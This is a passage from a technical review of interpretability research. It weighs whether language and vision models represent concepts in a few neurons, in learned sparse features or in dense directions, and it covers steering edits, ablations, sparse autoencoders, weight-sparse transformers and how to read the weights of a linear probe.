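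The third step is necessary because single outputs often don't behave as their slopes predict. Ernst and colleagues tested this on English-to-French translation in Llama 3.2 3B, using the 16 outputs with the largest predicted benefit. Changing some of them lowered the score of the correct word. For others, the score rose and fell as the change got stronger. The best strength differed between outputs and depended on which other output was changed at the same time.

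Such interactions arise because transformers multiply activations together. If a score is the product of two activations that are both 1, increasing either one to 2 adds 1 to the score, but increasing both to 2 adds 3. Estimating each activation's effect separately and summing them gives only 2. The optimization accounts for the difference by recomputing the slopes after each change.

Ernst and colleagues tested 12 tasks. In six, which they call abstractive, the answer isn't in the prompt, as in naming capitals or translating. In the other six, called extractive, the model has to pick a word from the prompt, such as the only fruit in a list. The table gives the average accuracy on prompts without examples. A function vector is a dense steering vector, built by averaging the outputs of selected attention heads and added to the residual stream. Its results use the best layer for each task,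 which gives it an advantage.

| Edit | Llama 3.2 3B, abstractive | Llama 3.2 3B, extractive | Qwen 3 8B, abstractive | Qwen 3 8B, extractive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 28% | 4% | 3% |
| Function vector | 57% | 63% | 33% | 43% |
| 64 head outputs, no refinement | 66% | 73% | 53% | 65% |
| 64 head outputs, refined | 89% | 98% | 87% | 98% |
| As many head outputs as the residual stream has coordinates, refined | 90% | 99% | 89% | 99% |

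Sets of 4 to 32 head outputs were enough to switch on the tasks, often matching the results of a prompt with ten examples. Sets this small worked much better when the outputs came from several layers, though a single layer could be enough for sets of 64 or more.

The comparison with function vectors gives the sparse edit an advantage, because Ernst and colleagues optimized it for each task, while a function vector is only an average. The last two rows are a fairer test of density because both edits were optimized the same way. Changing thousands of head outputs instead of 64 improved average accuracy by one or two percentage points in these two models, and by three in Gemma 3 4B. A dense edit therefore has almost no advantage over a well-chosen sparse one for switching these tasks on. However, the tasks are simple, and accuracy is based only on the first token of each answer.

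An optimized edit may work because it pushes a few numbers far enough to trigger a computation that normally depends on many more, so its success doesn't show that the model represents a task in 64 numbers. The architecture also gives head outputs, like the residual stream, no privileged basis.

Ernst and colleagues also steered open-ended text towards concepts such as legal terms or expressions of enjoyment. On this benchmark, using 1,024 head outputs worked about as well as recent dense methods, and using 64 matched some of the weaker dense methods. Ernst and colleagues then examined sets of 256 outputs for 150 concepts in Gemma 2 9B and found that 81 outputs appeared in more than 80% of the sets. These 81 can't be specific to any one concept, and they suggest that these outputs support processes that many concepts share. Related concepts had more similar sets, so the remaining outputs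 seem to carry some information about the particular concept.

### Units selected by contrast

Neuroscientists find the language areas of a person's brain by comparing its responses to sentences and to lists of made-up words. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) applied this contrast to 18 language models and selected the units that best distinguished sentences from the lists. Ablating these units severely damaged performance on language tasks, while ablating random units did not. Using the same approach, they found specialized units for reasoning and social tasks in some models but not in others.

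Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2026), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, used the method for 67 grammatical phenomena in seven models. For each phenomenon, they compared 1,000 pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one ungrammatical, and selected the 1% of units whose activations differed most reliably in size between the two. These units are coordinates of the residual stream, not MLP neurons, and 1% of them is still 860 units in Llama 3.2 3B.

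The selection was consistent across different pairs. When Kryvosheieva and colleagues split the pairs into two halves and selected units using each half, the two sets shared between 63% and 95% of their units, compared with 1% by chance. The sets for subject-verb agreement shared 23% of their units with those for other kinds of agreement, such as "this book" and "these books", but only 7% with those for unrelated phenomena. No unit in any model was selected for all 67 phenomena.

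Ablation had much weaker effects than this consistency might suggest. Setting the selected units to zero lowered accuracy on new sentence pairs by 7.6% on average, compared with 1.7% for random units. The average drop was 20.9% in Gemma 3 4B but 0.8% in a model from DeepSeek. The drops were no larger for phenomena with more consistent units. A unit can therefore respond reliably to a grammatical error without contributing much to the model's judgment of it.

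The contrast method did worse on other abilities. In *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) tested it on 11 language models and five models that also process images. To find units for theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others believe, they compared ten stories about false beliefs with ten about outdated photographs. For mathematics, they compared hard with easy arithmetic. They then set 1% of the units to zero.

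Ablating the selected units did not harm performance significantly more than ablating random units or the least active ones. On one mathematics benchmark, ablating the least active units did the most damage. On all three theory-of-mind benchmarks, ablating the units selected for mathematics did more damage than ablating those selected for theory of mind. Jamaa and colleagues concede that their sets of examples were small and narrow, but the result shows that a difference in activation is weak evidence that a model uses a unit.

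### Units selected by their effect

Attribution avoids part of this problem because it multiplies the difference in a neuron's activation by the slope of the output with respect to that activation. If a neuron's activation differs by 5 between two conditions and the slope is 0.01, its estimated effect is 0.05. A second neuron with a difference of 0.5 and a slope of 1 has an estimated effect of 0.5, ten times as large. Attribution therefore selects the second neuron, whereas a contrast that ranks neurons by the size of the difference would select the first if both were equally reliable.

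Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, studied 46 tasks in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. The tasks covered language, formal reasoning, reasoning about the physical world and social reasoning. For each task, they used attribution on pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16, to select the top 0.1% of MLP neurons. Two tasks from the same domain shared 12.9% of these neurons on average, compared with 3.0% for two tasks from different domains.

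To test whether the neurons mattered, they replaced the activations of one task's neurons while the model worked on another task, using the values from the version of the problem with the other answer. Accuracy fell by 25.9% on average if both tasks were from the same domain and by 2.5% if they weren't:

| Domain of the ablated neurons | Drop on other tasks in the domain | Drop on tasks in other domains |
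|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

Replacing the neurons' values with zeros or with averages gave similar results. Removing the language neurons caused grammatical errors, but the models could still largely reason. When the physical-reasoning neurons were removed instead, the models wrote well-formed sentences but drew wrong conclusions. On a smaller scale, *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025) reports that ablating key neurons for verbs changed the part of speech in 46.3% of cases, compared with 4.5% for random neurons.

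Han and colleagues succeeded where the contrast method had failed, but besides using slopes, they also used larger models, many more examples, and MLP neurons instead of residual coordinates. The effect was weakest for social reasoning, where the contrast method had also given mixed results.

In models of this size, 0.1% of the neurons is probably more than a thousand, and Han and colleagues didn't report that any one of them was decisive. That is a sparse set, but someone editing the model by hand would still have to change all of those neurons' activations at once, and many of them may also matter for other tasks in the same domain.

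## The case for sparse units that are learned or built in by training

A third group of researchers suspects that neurons are the wrong units to count. They think a model uses only a few concepts at a time, but that each concept is a direction spanning many neurons. One can learn these directions from a finished model with a sparse autoencoder, or train a model so that its own units line up with concepts.

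### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE takes an activation vector h from one place in the model, computes a strength for every feature and then rebuilds the vector:

f = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec

The first line is the encoder. Each row of W_enc is a template for one feature, and σ sets weak matches to zero. JumpReLU, a common choice of σ, does this below a learned threshold and leaves larger values unchanged. The second line is the decoder, which adds up the directions of the active features. If d_i is column i of W_dec, then ĥ = f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + … + b_dec. Training minimizes

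L = |h − ĥ|² + λ S(f)

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the sparsity penalty S(f) grows with the number or strength of active features. Raising λ makes the code sparser and the reconstruction worse. A TopK SAE keeps only the k largest feature strengths instead of using a penalty.

Changing feature i from f_i to a new value g changes the activation vector as follows:

h becomes h + (g − f_i) d_i

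In the earlier example of a concept shared equally by four neurons, d_i is (½, ½, ½, ½) and f_i is 2. Halving the feature changes one number in the SAE but lowers all four neurons from 1 to 0.5, so the edit is sparse in the learned basis and dense among neurons. Unlike adding a fixed direction, ablating a feature changes nothing on inputs where the feature is inactive.

Some experiments replace h with the edited reconstruction instead of adding to h only the change that the edit makes to the reconstruction. This discards whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct, so the model's behavior may change even if the edited feature is irrelevant to it.

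### Features as units of factual knowledge

Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *The Knowledge Microscope*, compared features and neurons in Gemma 2 2B and 9B. They selected units associated with known facts, ablated them and measured the relative drop in the probability of the correct answer. Ablating features of the residual stream after the MLP lowered this probability by 85% in the 2B model and 84% in the 9B model, compared with 45% and 43% for neurons. Ablating a single feature had about three times the effect of ablating a single neuron.

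A one-feature edit changes far more of the network than a one-neuron edit, so it should have some advantage. Other directions that involve many neurons are a better comparison. Editing features of the MLP activations lowered the probability by 73% and 78%, while the best alternative, independent component analysis, lowered it by 58% and 52%. Random directions had almost no effect. Density alone therefore doesn't explain the result, but reconstruction error might explain part of it, because Chen and colleagues replaced the whole activation with the SAE's edited reconstruction.

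They then tried to erase facts permanently. They fine-tuned the models on 1,500 invented private facts, such as a person's social security number, each with six phrasings. The neuron-based method zeroes all the output weights of each selected neuron. Their own method, FeatureErase, has three steps:

1. Select the features that are active for the private fact.
2. Map each feature back through the transposed encoder matrix, which gives its pattern across the MLP activations.
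3. Find where the pattern exceeds a threshold, and zero only the matching entries of the MLP's output weights.

| After erasure | 2B, FeatureErase | 2B, neurons | 9B, FeatureErase | 9B, neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private question no longer answered correctly | 81% | 62% | 70% | 58% |
| Same question in other words no longer answered correctly | 77% | 25% | 67% | 20% |
| Unrelated questions answered correctly | 60% | 19% | 65% | 20% |

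FeatureErase also changed perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, about a third as much. After whole neurons were erased, the model could often still recall the fact when the question was rephrased, and it lost unrelated knowledge. FeatureErase did better on both counts, but the edited model answered only 60% of unrelated questions correctly, so it still lost more than the one fact. The method can't replace a fact with a new one, and it has to spread each feature back over many weights because the features don't exist in the model itself.

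### How well features separate concepts

If a unit represents one concept, its activations should look different when that concept is present. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, scored this difference on a scale from 0, where a unit's activations have the same distribution for every concept, to 1, where the distributions don't overlap. On a dataset with 14 topics, the average score in Gemma 2 2B was 0.41 for the model's own units, 0.62 for a sparse autoencoder with about 16,000 features and 0.68 for one with about 65,000. For emotions, the improvement was about half as large, from 0.32 to 0.43 and 0.45.

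The model's own units here are coordinates of the hidden state, which has little or no privileged basis, so MLP neurons might have scored higher. Rarely active features also tend to score higher, because any unit whose activations all come from one concept gets a 1, even if it was active only once.

Fereidouni and colleagues compared the 80 most active units for each of four parts of speech. Among the model's own units, about 38% were common to all four. With the smaller SAE, about 18% were still common to all four.

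Their erasure tests show that a sparse edit needs more than a good unit. Setting the selected units to zero worked better with SAE features than with the model's own coordinates in only 19 of 40 comparisons, no better than a coin toss. Features won 38 of 40 comparisons when Fereidouni and colleagues instead scaled each activation according to its value:

x becomes (1 − p) x

Here p is the probability that a value like x comes from the target concept, assuming all concepts are equally common. If a value is three times as likely under the target as under the only other concept, p is ¾ and the edit keeps a quarter of the activation. The method doesn't change unusual values, because p would be unreliable for them. Features were more useful than coordinates, but only if the edit accounted for the other concepts that each feature still responded to.

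### Splitting, absorption and weak probes

The sparsity penalty can itself produce misleading features. In feature splitting, an SAE divides one concept among several narrower features, so ablating one of them removes only part of the concept. Chen and colleagues saw their features split into finer ones as they made the SAE larger.

Feature absorption is harder to notice. Suppose a model represents "mammal" and "pig" along separate directions. An SAE with one feature for each concept needs two active features for every pig. It needs only one if the pig feature includes the mammal direction and the mammal feature responds to every mammal except pigs. The reconstruction is just as good, and the code is sparser. *A is for Absorption* (2024) proves that for a pair of nested concepts like this one, the sparsity loss falls as absorption increases, as long as the narrower concept sometimes occurs.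 If someone then ablates the "mammal" feature, the model will still treat pigs as mammals. *SAEBench* (2025) gives the example of a feature for words starting with S that misses an arbitrary 5% of them.

The features also depend on the SAE. Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues (2025), in *TopK Language Models*, cite evidence that two SAEs trained on the same activations from different random starting points learn different features. They add that when a feature is missing, it is unclear whether the model lacks the concept or the SAE failed to find it.

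If features are the model's concepts, they should at least make concepts easier to read. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks with activations from Gemma 2 9B. Its SAE probes used the 16 or 128 features whose averages differed most between the two classes, while ordinary probes used the full activation vector. To imitate a practitioner, Kantamneni and colleagues chose the best probe for each task on validation data, first from ordinary probes only and then with SAE probes added. They chose an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, but adding SAE probes to the options slightly lowered average performance on new data.

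On average, features made no meaningful difference when labels were few, unbalanced or partly wrong, the conditions in which the researchers had expected them to help most. When the test examples differed systematically from the training examples, for instance by being in another language, SAE probes often did worse than ordinary ones. Some SAE probes had relied on irrelevant features. A probe for the phrase "living room" used a feature described as responding to materials for scientific experiments. Keeping only the most relevant of that probe's eight features improved its score by only 0.024, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

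The ordinary probe's advantage over 16 SAE features counts against the idea that an SAE recovers the model's concepts cleanly. It doesn't show that the concept is dense, because an ordinary probe can use every coordinate. Kantamneni and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which SAE features were worse than neurons at separating facts about geography, the opposite of what Chen and colleagues found for facts in general.

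### Weight-sparse transformers

These problems arise partly because an SAE describes a model that has already been trained. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) instead trained small transformers on Python code while keeping most weights at zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest entries of each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. They tightened this limit during training until, in the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They also allowed only about a quarter of the activations to be nonzero.

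When most of a model's weights are constrained to be zero, each neuron reads from and writes to only a few residual coordinates, so spreading a concept over many coordinates uses up scarce nonzero weights. The constraint also gives the residual stream a privileged basis, because rotating the coordinates would make most of the zero weights nonzero.

Gao and colleagues looked for the smallest circuit that could perform each of 20 simple coding tasks. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted text equally well. The circuit for closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it uses two MLP neurons. One is active on any opening quotation mark, while the other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second to the end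 of the string. These parts have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them.

Gao and colleagues then used a single unit to edit a dense model. They trained a sparse model alongside it, with bridges that map between the two models' activations at every layer. One residual coordinate in the sparse model encoded whether a quotation mark was single or double. They changed this coordinate from its double value to its single value, and a linear map translated the change into the dense model, whose probability of writing a single mark rose steeply. A similar edit made the dense model more likely to write a colon where a new line belonged, but the effect was weaker. In both cases, changing one coordinate of the sparse model edited the dense model along a direction, much as with an SAE feature.

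Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they doubt that the method will ever produce a frontier model. Even in these small models, harder tasks involved concepts spread over several units that also did other things. Gao and colleagues suggest that wider models might solve this, or that a little superposition might be useful.

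Most individual weights also remain unexplained. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, removed single MLP weights and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short rule for when each weight matters. A rule passed if, on new text, restoring the weight only where the rule applied undid at least 75% of the damage and restoring it everywhere else undid at most 25%. Rules passed reliably for 15% of the nonzero weights in a model from Gao and colleagues and for 9.6% in another sparse model. In two dense models, the figures were 1.5% and 0.4%.

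### Models with 64 active coordinates

Takahashi and colleagues constrained activations instead of weights. In all but the last two layers, their models keep only the 64 largest of 1,024 or 2,048 hidden-state entries and set the rest to zero. The hidden state then behaves like the code of a TopK SAE, so there is no separate SAE and no reconstruction error. The units are residual-stream coordinates rather than MLP neurons, but keeping only the largest entries gives them a privileged basis.

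To steer a model, Takahashi and colleagues added a constant to one coordinate at every position. When they raised a coordinate associated with work, a story that began "Once upon a time" turned to a power plant and a challenging project. Raising a coordinate associated with numbers produced a broken string of number words. They give only a handful of examples and don't measure how often such edits work or how much they harm the text.

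They describe performance as largely unharmed, but their own results for the largest model, with 24 layers and 2,048 coordinates, don't support this:

| Test | Ordinary model | TopK model |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on held-out text (lower is better) | 9.33 | 11.63 |
| LAMBADA: predict the last word of a passage | 38.8% | 35.1% |
| ARC-Easy: school science questions | 64.1% | 32.6% |
| HellaSwag: choose the best continuation | 37.5% | 27.9% |
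| Winogrande: decide what a pronoun refers to | 53.2% | 52.3% |

Guessing would score about 25% on ARC-Easy and HellaSwag, so the TopK model lost most of the ordinary model's advantage over chance on both. The small gap on Winogrande isn't reassuring, because both models score close to the 50% expected from guessing.

### Units that compute "and" and "and not"

In *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, Oskin (2026) changed what each unit can compute. Each feed-forward unit combines two detectors, A and B, whose values lie between 0 and 1. Half of the units output AB, which is high only if both detectors are high, and half output A(1 − B), which is high only if A is high and B is low. The attention layers use similar detectors. The output weights are unconstrained.

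Readable detectors should be close to 0 or 1, so Oskin added a penalty on v(1 − v), where v is a detector's value. This backfired because the average penalty is

E[v(1 − v)] = μ(1 − μ) − var

where μ is the detector's mean and var its variance. A useful detector that is 1 on half of all inputs and 0 on the rest has a penalty of zero, but so does one that is always 1. Training mostly produced constant detectors, and only 2% of those in the feed-forward layers were both decisive and responsive to the input. A second penalty for very low variance raised this to 25%. Letting each unit learn how far to behave like an ordinary neuron raised it to 78%.

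Oskin then edited single units to promote a chosen word and measured how much the model's predictions changed where the unit was inactive. For edits of equal strength, this side effect was 184 times smaller than in an ordinary model in layers 6 to 8, 52 times smaller in layers 9 to 11, and only 1.4 times smaller in the earliest layers. Oskin also rewrote one unit's two detectors to respond to "king" and "France". The unit then activated only in contexts that contained both, which an ordinary neuron with a single weighted sum can't do in the same way. This shows that one unit can detect a combination, but not yet that the edit usefully changes what the model writes.

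Perplexity and benchmark scores were about the same as for an ordinary model of the same size. But the models have only 125 million parameters, and Oskin trained each version once, so small differences between versions could be due to chance.

Even here, many concepts were not sparse. Removing any one "and" unit had almost no effect on the loss, although removing all of them raised it by 0.65. To find out whether the units were duplicates, Oskin removed their combined output from a layer and restored it along a limited number of directions. In the first layer, four directions recovered 95% of the effect, so most units there were duplicates, but it took about 256 directions in layers 9 and 10. One unit could detect a new line perfectly, but a concept related to sentence and clause boundaries was spread over 21 units.

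A further penalty on units that are active together removed many copies. Editing one unit was then enough to change a concept, compared with a median group of 562 units without the penalty, and the side effects were about 100 times smaller. However, fewer detectors (62%) met the readability criteria. According to Oskin, the penalty doesn't gather abstract concepts onto fewer units, and a model that shares less between concepts might perform worse on unfamiliar combinations, which these experiments didn't test.

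### Where the three positions disagree

The three positions lead to different expectations about the same experiments. If concepts are dense among neurons, a linear probe should need many neurons, but its weights can also be dense because it is cancelling noise, so dense weights alone don't show that the concept is dense. If a few neurons are enough, a sparse edit should match a dense one without more side effects, whereas supporters of SAEs expect this only for edits to learned features. When changing one neuron fails, the concept may be spread out, other neurons may duplicate it, or the chosen neuron may have been irrelevant. The sharpest disagreement is over whether a model stores each fact in a place that an editor can find, and whether that place consists of neurons, features or neither.

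## What the weights of a linear probe show

A linear probe on a layer of 4,096 neurons has 4,096 weights, which are easy to get and give some evidence of how many neurons represent the concept. Five large weights with the rest close to zero suggest that five neurons represent it, while thousands of weights of similar size suggest that it involves the whole layer. The weights alone don't establish either conclusion, and interpreting them requires a measure of density and a baseline to compare it with.

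### Measuring density

A plot of the absolute weights, sorted from largest to smallest, gives a first impression. The curve falls steeply for a sparse direction and gradually for a dense one. To put a number on this, square every weight and divide the sum of the k largest squares by the sum of all the squares. The result is the share of squared length in the top k weights. The participation ratio condenses the whole curve into one number:

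PR = (Σ w_i²)² / Σ w_i⁴

If k weights have the same size a and the others are zero, the participation ratio is (k a²)² / (k a⁴) = k. The ratio is therefore roughly the number of neurons that contribute to the direction. It is 1 for the direction (1, 0, 0, 0) and 4 for (½, ½, ½, ½).

A random direction makes a good baseline. One way to get one is to draw each weight from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with variance σ². The average of w² is then σ² and the average of w⁴ is 3σ⁴, so for n weights

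PR ≈ (nσ²)² / (3nσ⁴) = n/3

For 4,096 weights, that is about 1,365. In a random direction, some weights are larger than others by chance. The largest 1% (41 weights) account for about 8% of the squared length, and the largest 510 or so account for half.

| Direction over 4,096 neurons | Participation ratio | Share in the largest weight | Share in the top 41 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron | 1 | 100% | 100% |
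| 41 neurons equally | 41 | 2.4% | 100% |
| One neuron with half the squared length, the rest random | 4 | 50% | 54% |
| Random | 1,365 | 0.3% | 8% |
| All neurons equally | 4,096 | 0.02% | 1% |

A single number can't fully describe how a probe's weights are spread across neurons. In the mixed case, the participation ratio is only 4 because the largest weight dominates the sum of fourth powers, yet the other 4,095 neurons hold half of the squared length.

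### The sentiment neuron

The best-known probe with its weight concentrated on a few units comes from a recurrent network that reads text one character at a time and updates a list of numbers, its state, after each one. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained this network, which had 4,096 units, to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews. They then trained linear probes on its final state to separate positive from negative reviews, using an L1 penalty, which adds λ Σ|w_i| to the loss and pushes many weights to exactly zero. According to OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), the probe used surprisingly few units, which led the researchers to a single unit that tracked sentiment.

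A threshold on this unit alone classified IMDB film reviews with 92.30% accuracy, compared with 92.88% for a probe on all 4,096 units. Using the other 4,095 units removed only about one error in 13. When Radford and colleagues fixed the unit at 1 or −1 while the network generated text, it mostly produced positive or negative reviews to match, though the negative ones sometimes contained positive sentences.

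Chada's May 2017 blog post *Sentiment Neuron* plotted the weights of an L1 probe on Yelp reviews. One unit had by far the largest weight, and a few others stood out less. The top unit alone scored 93.67%, and a probe on all units scored 94.86%.

Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, tested how well a classifier could detect sentiment without the sentiment neuron. Removing the neuron barely reduced accuracy and in some cases may have improved it. A classifier using 100 randomly chosen neurons did better than one using the sentiment neuron. A random 100 out of 4,096 would include the sentiment neuron only about once in 40 draws, so many other neurons must also carry information about sentiment.

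Both findings can be true, because a concept can be readable from one unit and also from many others. In a recurrent network, the new state depends on the whole previous state, so other units can easily come to encode the same information as the sentiment unit. The L1 penalty hides these copies because, once the probe uses the cleanest unit, the others add little and the penalty sets most of their weights to zero.

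The training data may also partly explain why a single unit dominates. Sentiment helps predict almost any product review, and OpenAI reported that the model struggled more the further a text was from a review. The final state is also an imperfect measure because it is particularly sensitive to a review's last sentences, as Donnelly and Roegiest showed with adversarial examples.

An L1 probe sometimes uses several activations rather than one. *BARTSmiles* (2022) describes L1 probes on a language model trained on molecules. In one of the easiest tasks, the best single activation scored 0.77, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but seven activations together scored 0.987.

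### Hundreds of visual concepts

In *Net2Vec*, Fong and Vedaldi (2018) compared single filters with combinations of filters in AlexNet for 1,189 visual concepts. They used more than 60,000 images with labels for scenes, objects, parts, materials, textures and colors. For each concept, they learned one weight per filter to decide whether an image contains the concept (classification). For the 682 concepts outlined in the images, they also learned a second set of weights to mark the pixels the concept covers (segmentation).

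In conv5, AlexNet's last convolutional layer, the learned weights did at least as well as the best single filter for 88.1% of concepts in classification and 75.7% in segmentation. The comparison favors the learned weights, which weakens it as evidence for dense codes. A weight vector with one nonzero entry is equivalent to a single filter, so the learned weights should never do worse unless training goes wrong.

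When a combination of filters did worse than a single filter, the probe had usually overfitted. Of the 133 concepts for which the combination was worse in conv5 classification, 103 had at most 20 positive training images, and all but one had fewer than 100. In segmentation, very small objects caused further failures. These exceptions are therefore not evidence that a single filter encodes those concepts best.

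The number of filters at which accuracy stops improving is more informative. Fong and Vedaldi kept only the filters with the largest absolute weights and trained a new probe on them. In classification, accuracy leveled off by about 50 filters for most categories and near 15 for scenes. In segmentation, performance peaked at 8 filters for materials and parts, 16 for objects and 128 for colors.

Fifty filters are about a fifth of the layer's 256. Even in a random direction over all 256 filters, the 50 largest weights would hold about 64% of the squared length. A plateau at 50 filters therefore rules out a one-filter code for most concepts, but it is compatible with a fairly dense direction.

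The weights still indicated how useful individual filters were. For 82% of the concepts with outlines, a filter's positive weight in conv5 correlated significantly with how well that filter segmented the concept on its own. But filters that were good for one concept were often good for several, such as one that responded to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows.

In *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data*, Konz, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) limited probes to a few units in ResNet-18, an image classifier. They tested the probes on snakes and on transitions from fine to coarse detail. The sparse probes detected both concepts to some extent, but much less accurately than probes without a limit.

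Konz and colleagues also estimated which training images had most influenced the probes' predictions. For the sparse snake probes, almost all of these images contained a honeycomb texture that looks like snake scales. A probe with few units may therefore have detected a simpler property that usually accompanies the concept. Removing the 10,000 most influential images and retraining the network didn't change how accuracy varied with the number of units, so this relationship doesn't depend on a few examples. However, the test sets contained only 170 images for snakes and 20 for the other concept.

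### Sparse probes in language models

The largest survey of this kind in language models is *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, in which Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues trained sparse probes for more than 100 concepts. They used seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and the probes read MLP neurons after the nonlinearity. Their main procedure has four steps:

1. Keep the neurons whose average activation differs most between examples with and without the concept.
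2. Train a probe on these neurons.
3. Keep only the neurons with the largest weights and train a new probe on them.
4. Repeat the third step until k neurons remain, for values of k from 256 down to 1.

For small k, Gurnee and colleagues also used an optimization method that provably finds the best set of k neurons among the candidates. They scored the probes by F1, which combines precision (the share of detections that are correct) and recall (the share of true cases that the probe detects).

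The number of neurons involved depended strongly on the layer and the type of concept. In early layers, compound words such as "social security" involved several neurons, each of which also responded to many unrelated phrases. Gurnee and colleagues added up the activations of three of these neurons from the same layer, and the sum separated "social security" from other word pairs almost perfectly because few other phrases activated all three. Neurons in early layers also tended to have large input weights and strongly negative biases, as toy models of superposition predict.

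Middle layers contained single neurons for the general context of a passage, such as French text, code in the programming language Go or patent documents. This fits the theory that rare concepts share neurons and common, important ones have their own. A particular two-word phrase is rare, and only one such phrase can end at a given token, so phrases can share neurons with little interference. Sharing would cause more interference for a context such as French, which applies to every token in a passage and can occur together with many other concepts.

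Larger models represented concepts with fewer neurons on average, but the trend differed between concepts. Representations of programming languages and of facts about people, such as their occupation, became sparser as models grew, while those of parts of speech and compound words hardly changed. Some simple properties of the text were represented more sparsely in the smallest models. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a larger model can split a broad concept among more specific neurons. For instance, a word in capital letters can be an abbreviation, a Python constant or part of a shouted sentence. If a model had separate neurons for each case, its representation of capital letters would look denser.

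A probe may need several neurons even without superposition, as in Olah's example of colored shapes. A probe for living female soccer players could need three neurons because separate neurons encode "living", "female" and "plays soccer". A probe for athletes could need one neuron per sport, but only one of those neurons is active for any given athlete, which distinguishes this case from superposition. When a concept combines several features, as with the soccer players, the neurons are active together with or without superposition, so co-activation can't distinguish the two.

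All seven models come from one family and had the same training data, and the largest is small by current standards. The 2025 and 2026 studies of newer models, such as those by Arora et al. and Han et al., mostly chose neurons by their estimated effect on the output instead of by probe weights. These studies provide better evidence about what a model uses, but they don't update the survey of which concepts are readable from one neuron.

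The weights on single coordinates of a residual stream direction mean little, because those axes are mostly arbitrary. One can instead count the neurons that write along the direction by taking the cosine between it and each neuron's output weights. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that in GPT-2 small, these cosines were extremely heavy-tailed for a sentiment direction, with a few neurons far better aligned than most. One of these few neurons responded to words like "however" after something negative. A direction can therefore be dense across coordinates even when a small group of neurons writes much of it.

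### A large weight doesn't make a neuron dedicated

One neuron in the Pythia models detected the titles of scientific papers with an F1 above 0.95. But when Gurnee and colleagues counted everything that activated it, titles made up less than half. Most of the rest were section headings, which were too rare among the negative examples to lower the score.

The most strongly activating examples can be just as misleading. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) set each channel of the image classifier ResNet-50 to zero and measured the change in accuracy and loss on every image. On average, the 100 of 50,000 images that activated a channel most accounted for only 1.5% of its total effect. For example, one channel responded most strongly to snow and skiing, but also responded more weakly to dog-like animals.

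Oikarinen and Weng therefore described each neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, the reverse of a probe, which describes a concept as a weighted sum of neurons. The two descriptions can differ. For example, a probe for skiing could put a large weight on this channel, even though a description of the channel would also have to include dogs.

### Penalties, copies and scale

Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018), in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, proposed a supervised method for finding the neurons most relevant to a linguistic property, and many later studies have ranked neurons by the weights of a trained probe. These rankings depend on the penalty added to the probe's training loss, commonly L1 or L2. An L2 penalty adds (λ/2) Σ w_i² to the loss. Its gradient for each weight is λw_i, which shrinks with the weight, so L2 weights rarely reach zero. The gradient of an L1 penalty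 keeps the same magnitude, λ, however small the weight is, so L1 can set weights to exactly zero.

Suppose ten neurons carry the same signal, nine with strength 1 and one with strength 1.1. Any weights that produce the same total signal give the same predictions, so only the penalty determines which weights the probe learns. L1 puts all the weight on the strongest neuron, because this gives the smallest sum of absolute weights. L2 spreads the weight in proportion to the neurons' strengths. The participation ratio is 1 with L1 and just under 10 with L2, although the activations and predictions are the same.

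Differences in activation scale cause a similar problem. If two neurons contribute equally to a probe's output but one has activations ten times as large, its weight is ten times smaller. The participation ratio of the weights (1, 0.1) is 1.02, which suggests that the probe relies on a single neuron. Dividing every activation by its standard deviation before training removes this effect. Radford and colleagues limited it by passing each unit through a function that keeps its value between −1 and 1. The problem can be severe in the residual stream of a transformer, where a few coordinates take extreme values and can matter a lot to a probe despite having tiny weights.

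### Filters and patterns

Even with the right scale and no penalty, a probe can put weight on neurons that only help cancel noise in other neurons. Haufe and colleagues (2014) studied the same problem in brain recordings. They called the weights w a filter, to distinguish them from the pattern that the concept produces in the activations. For a single concept, this pattern is proportional to Cov(h)w, where Cov(h) is the covariance matrix of the activations h.

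In the earlier example, two neurons have activations c + e and e, where c is the concept and e is noise, and the best filter is (1, −1). If c is 0 or 1 equally often, its variance is 0.25. If the noise has a variance of 1, the first neuron has a variance of 1.25, the second has a variance of 1 and their covariance is 1. The two entries of Cov(h)w are then

1.25 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0.25

1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0

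The pattern is (0.25, 0), so it correctly leaves out the second neuron.

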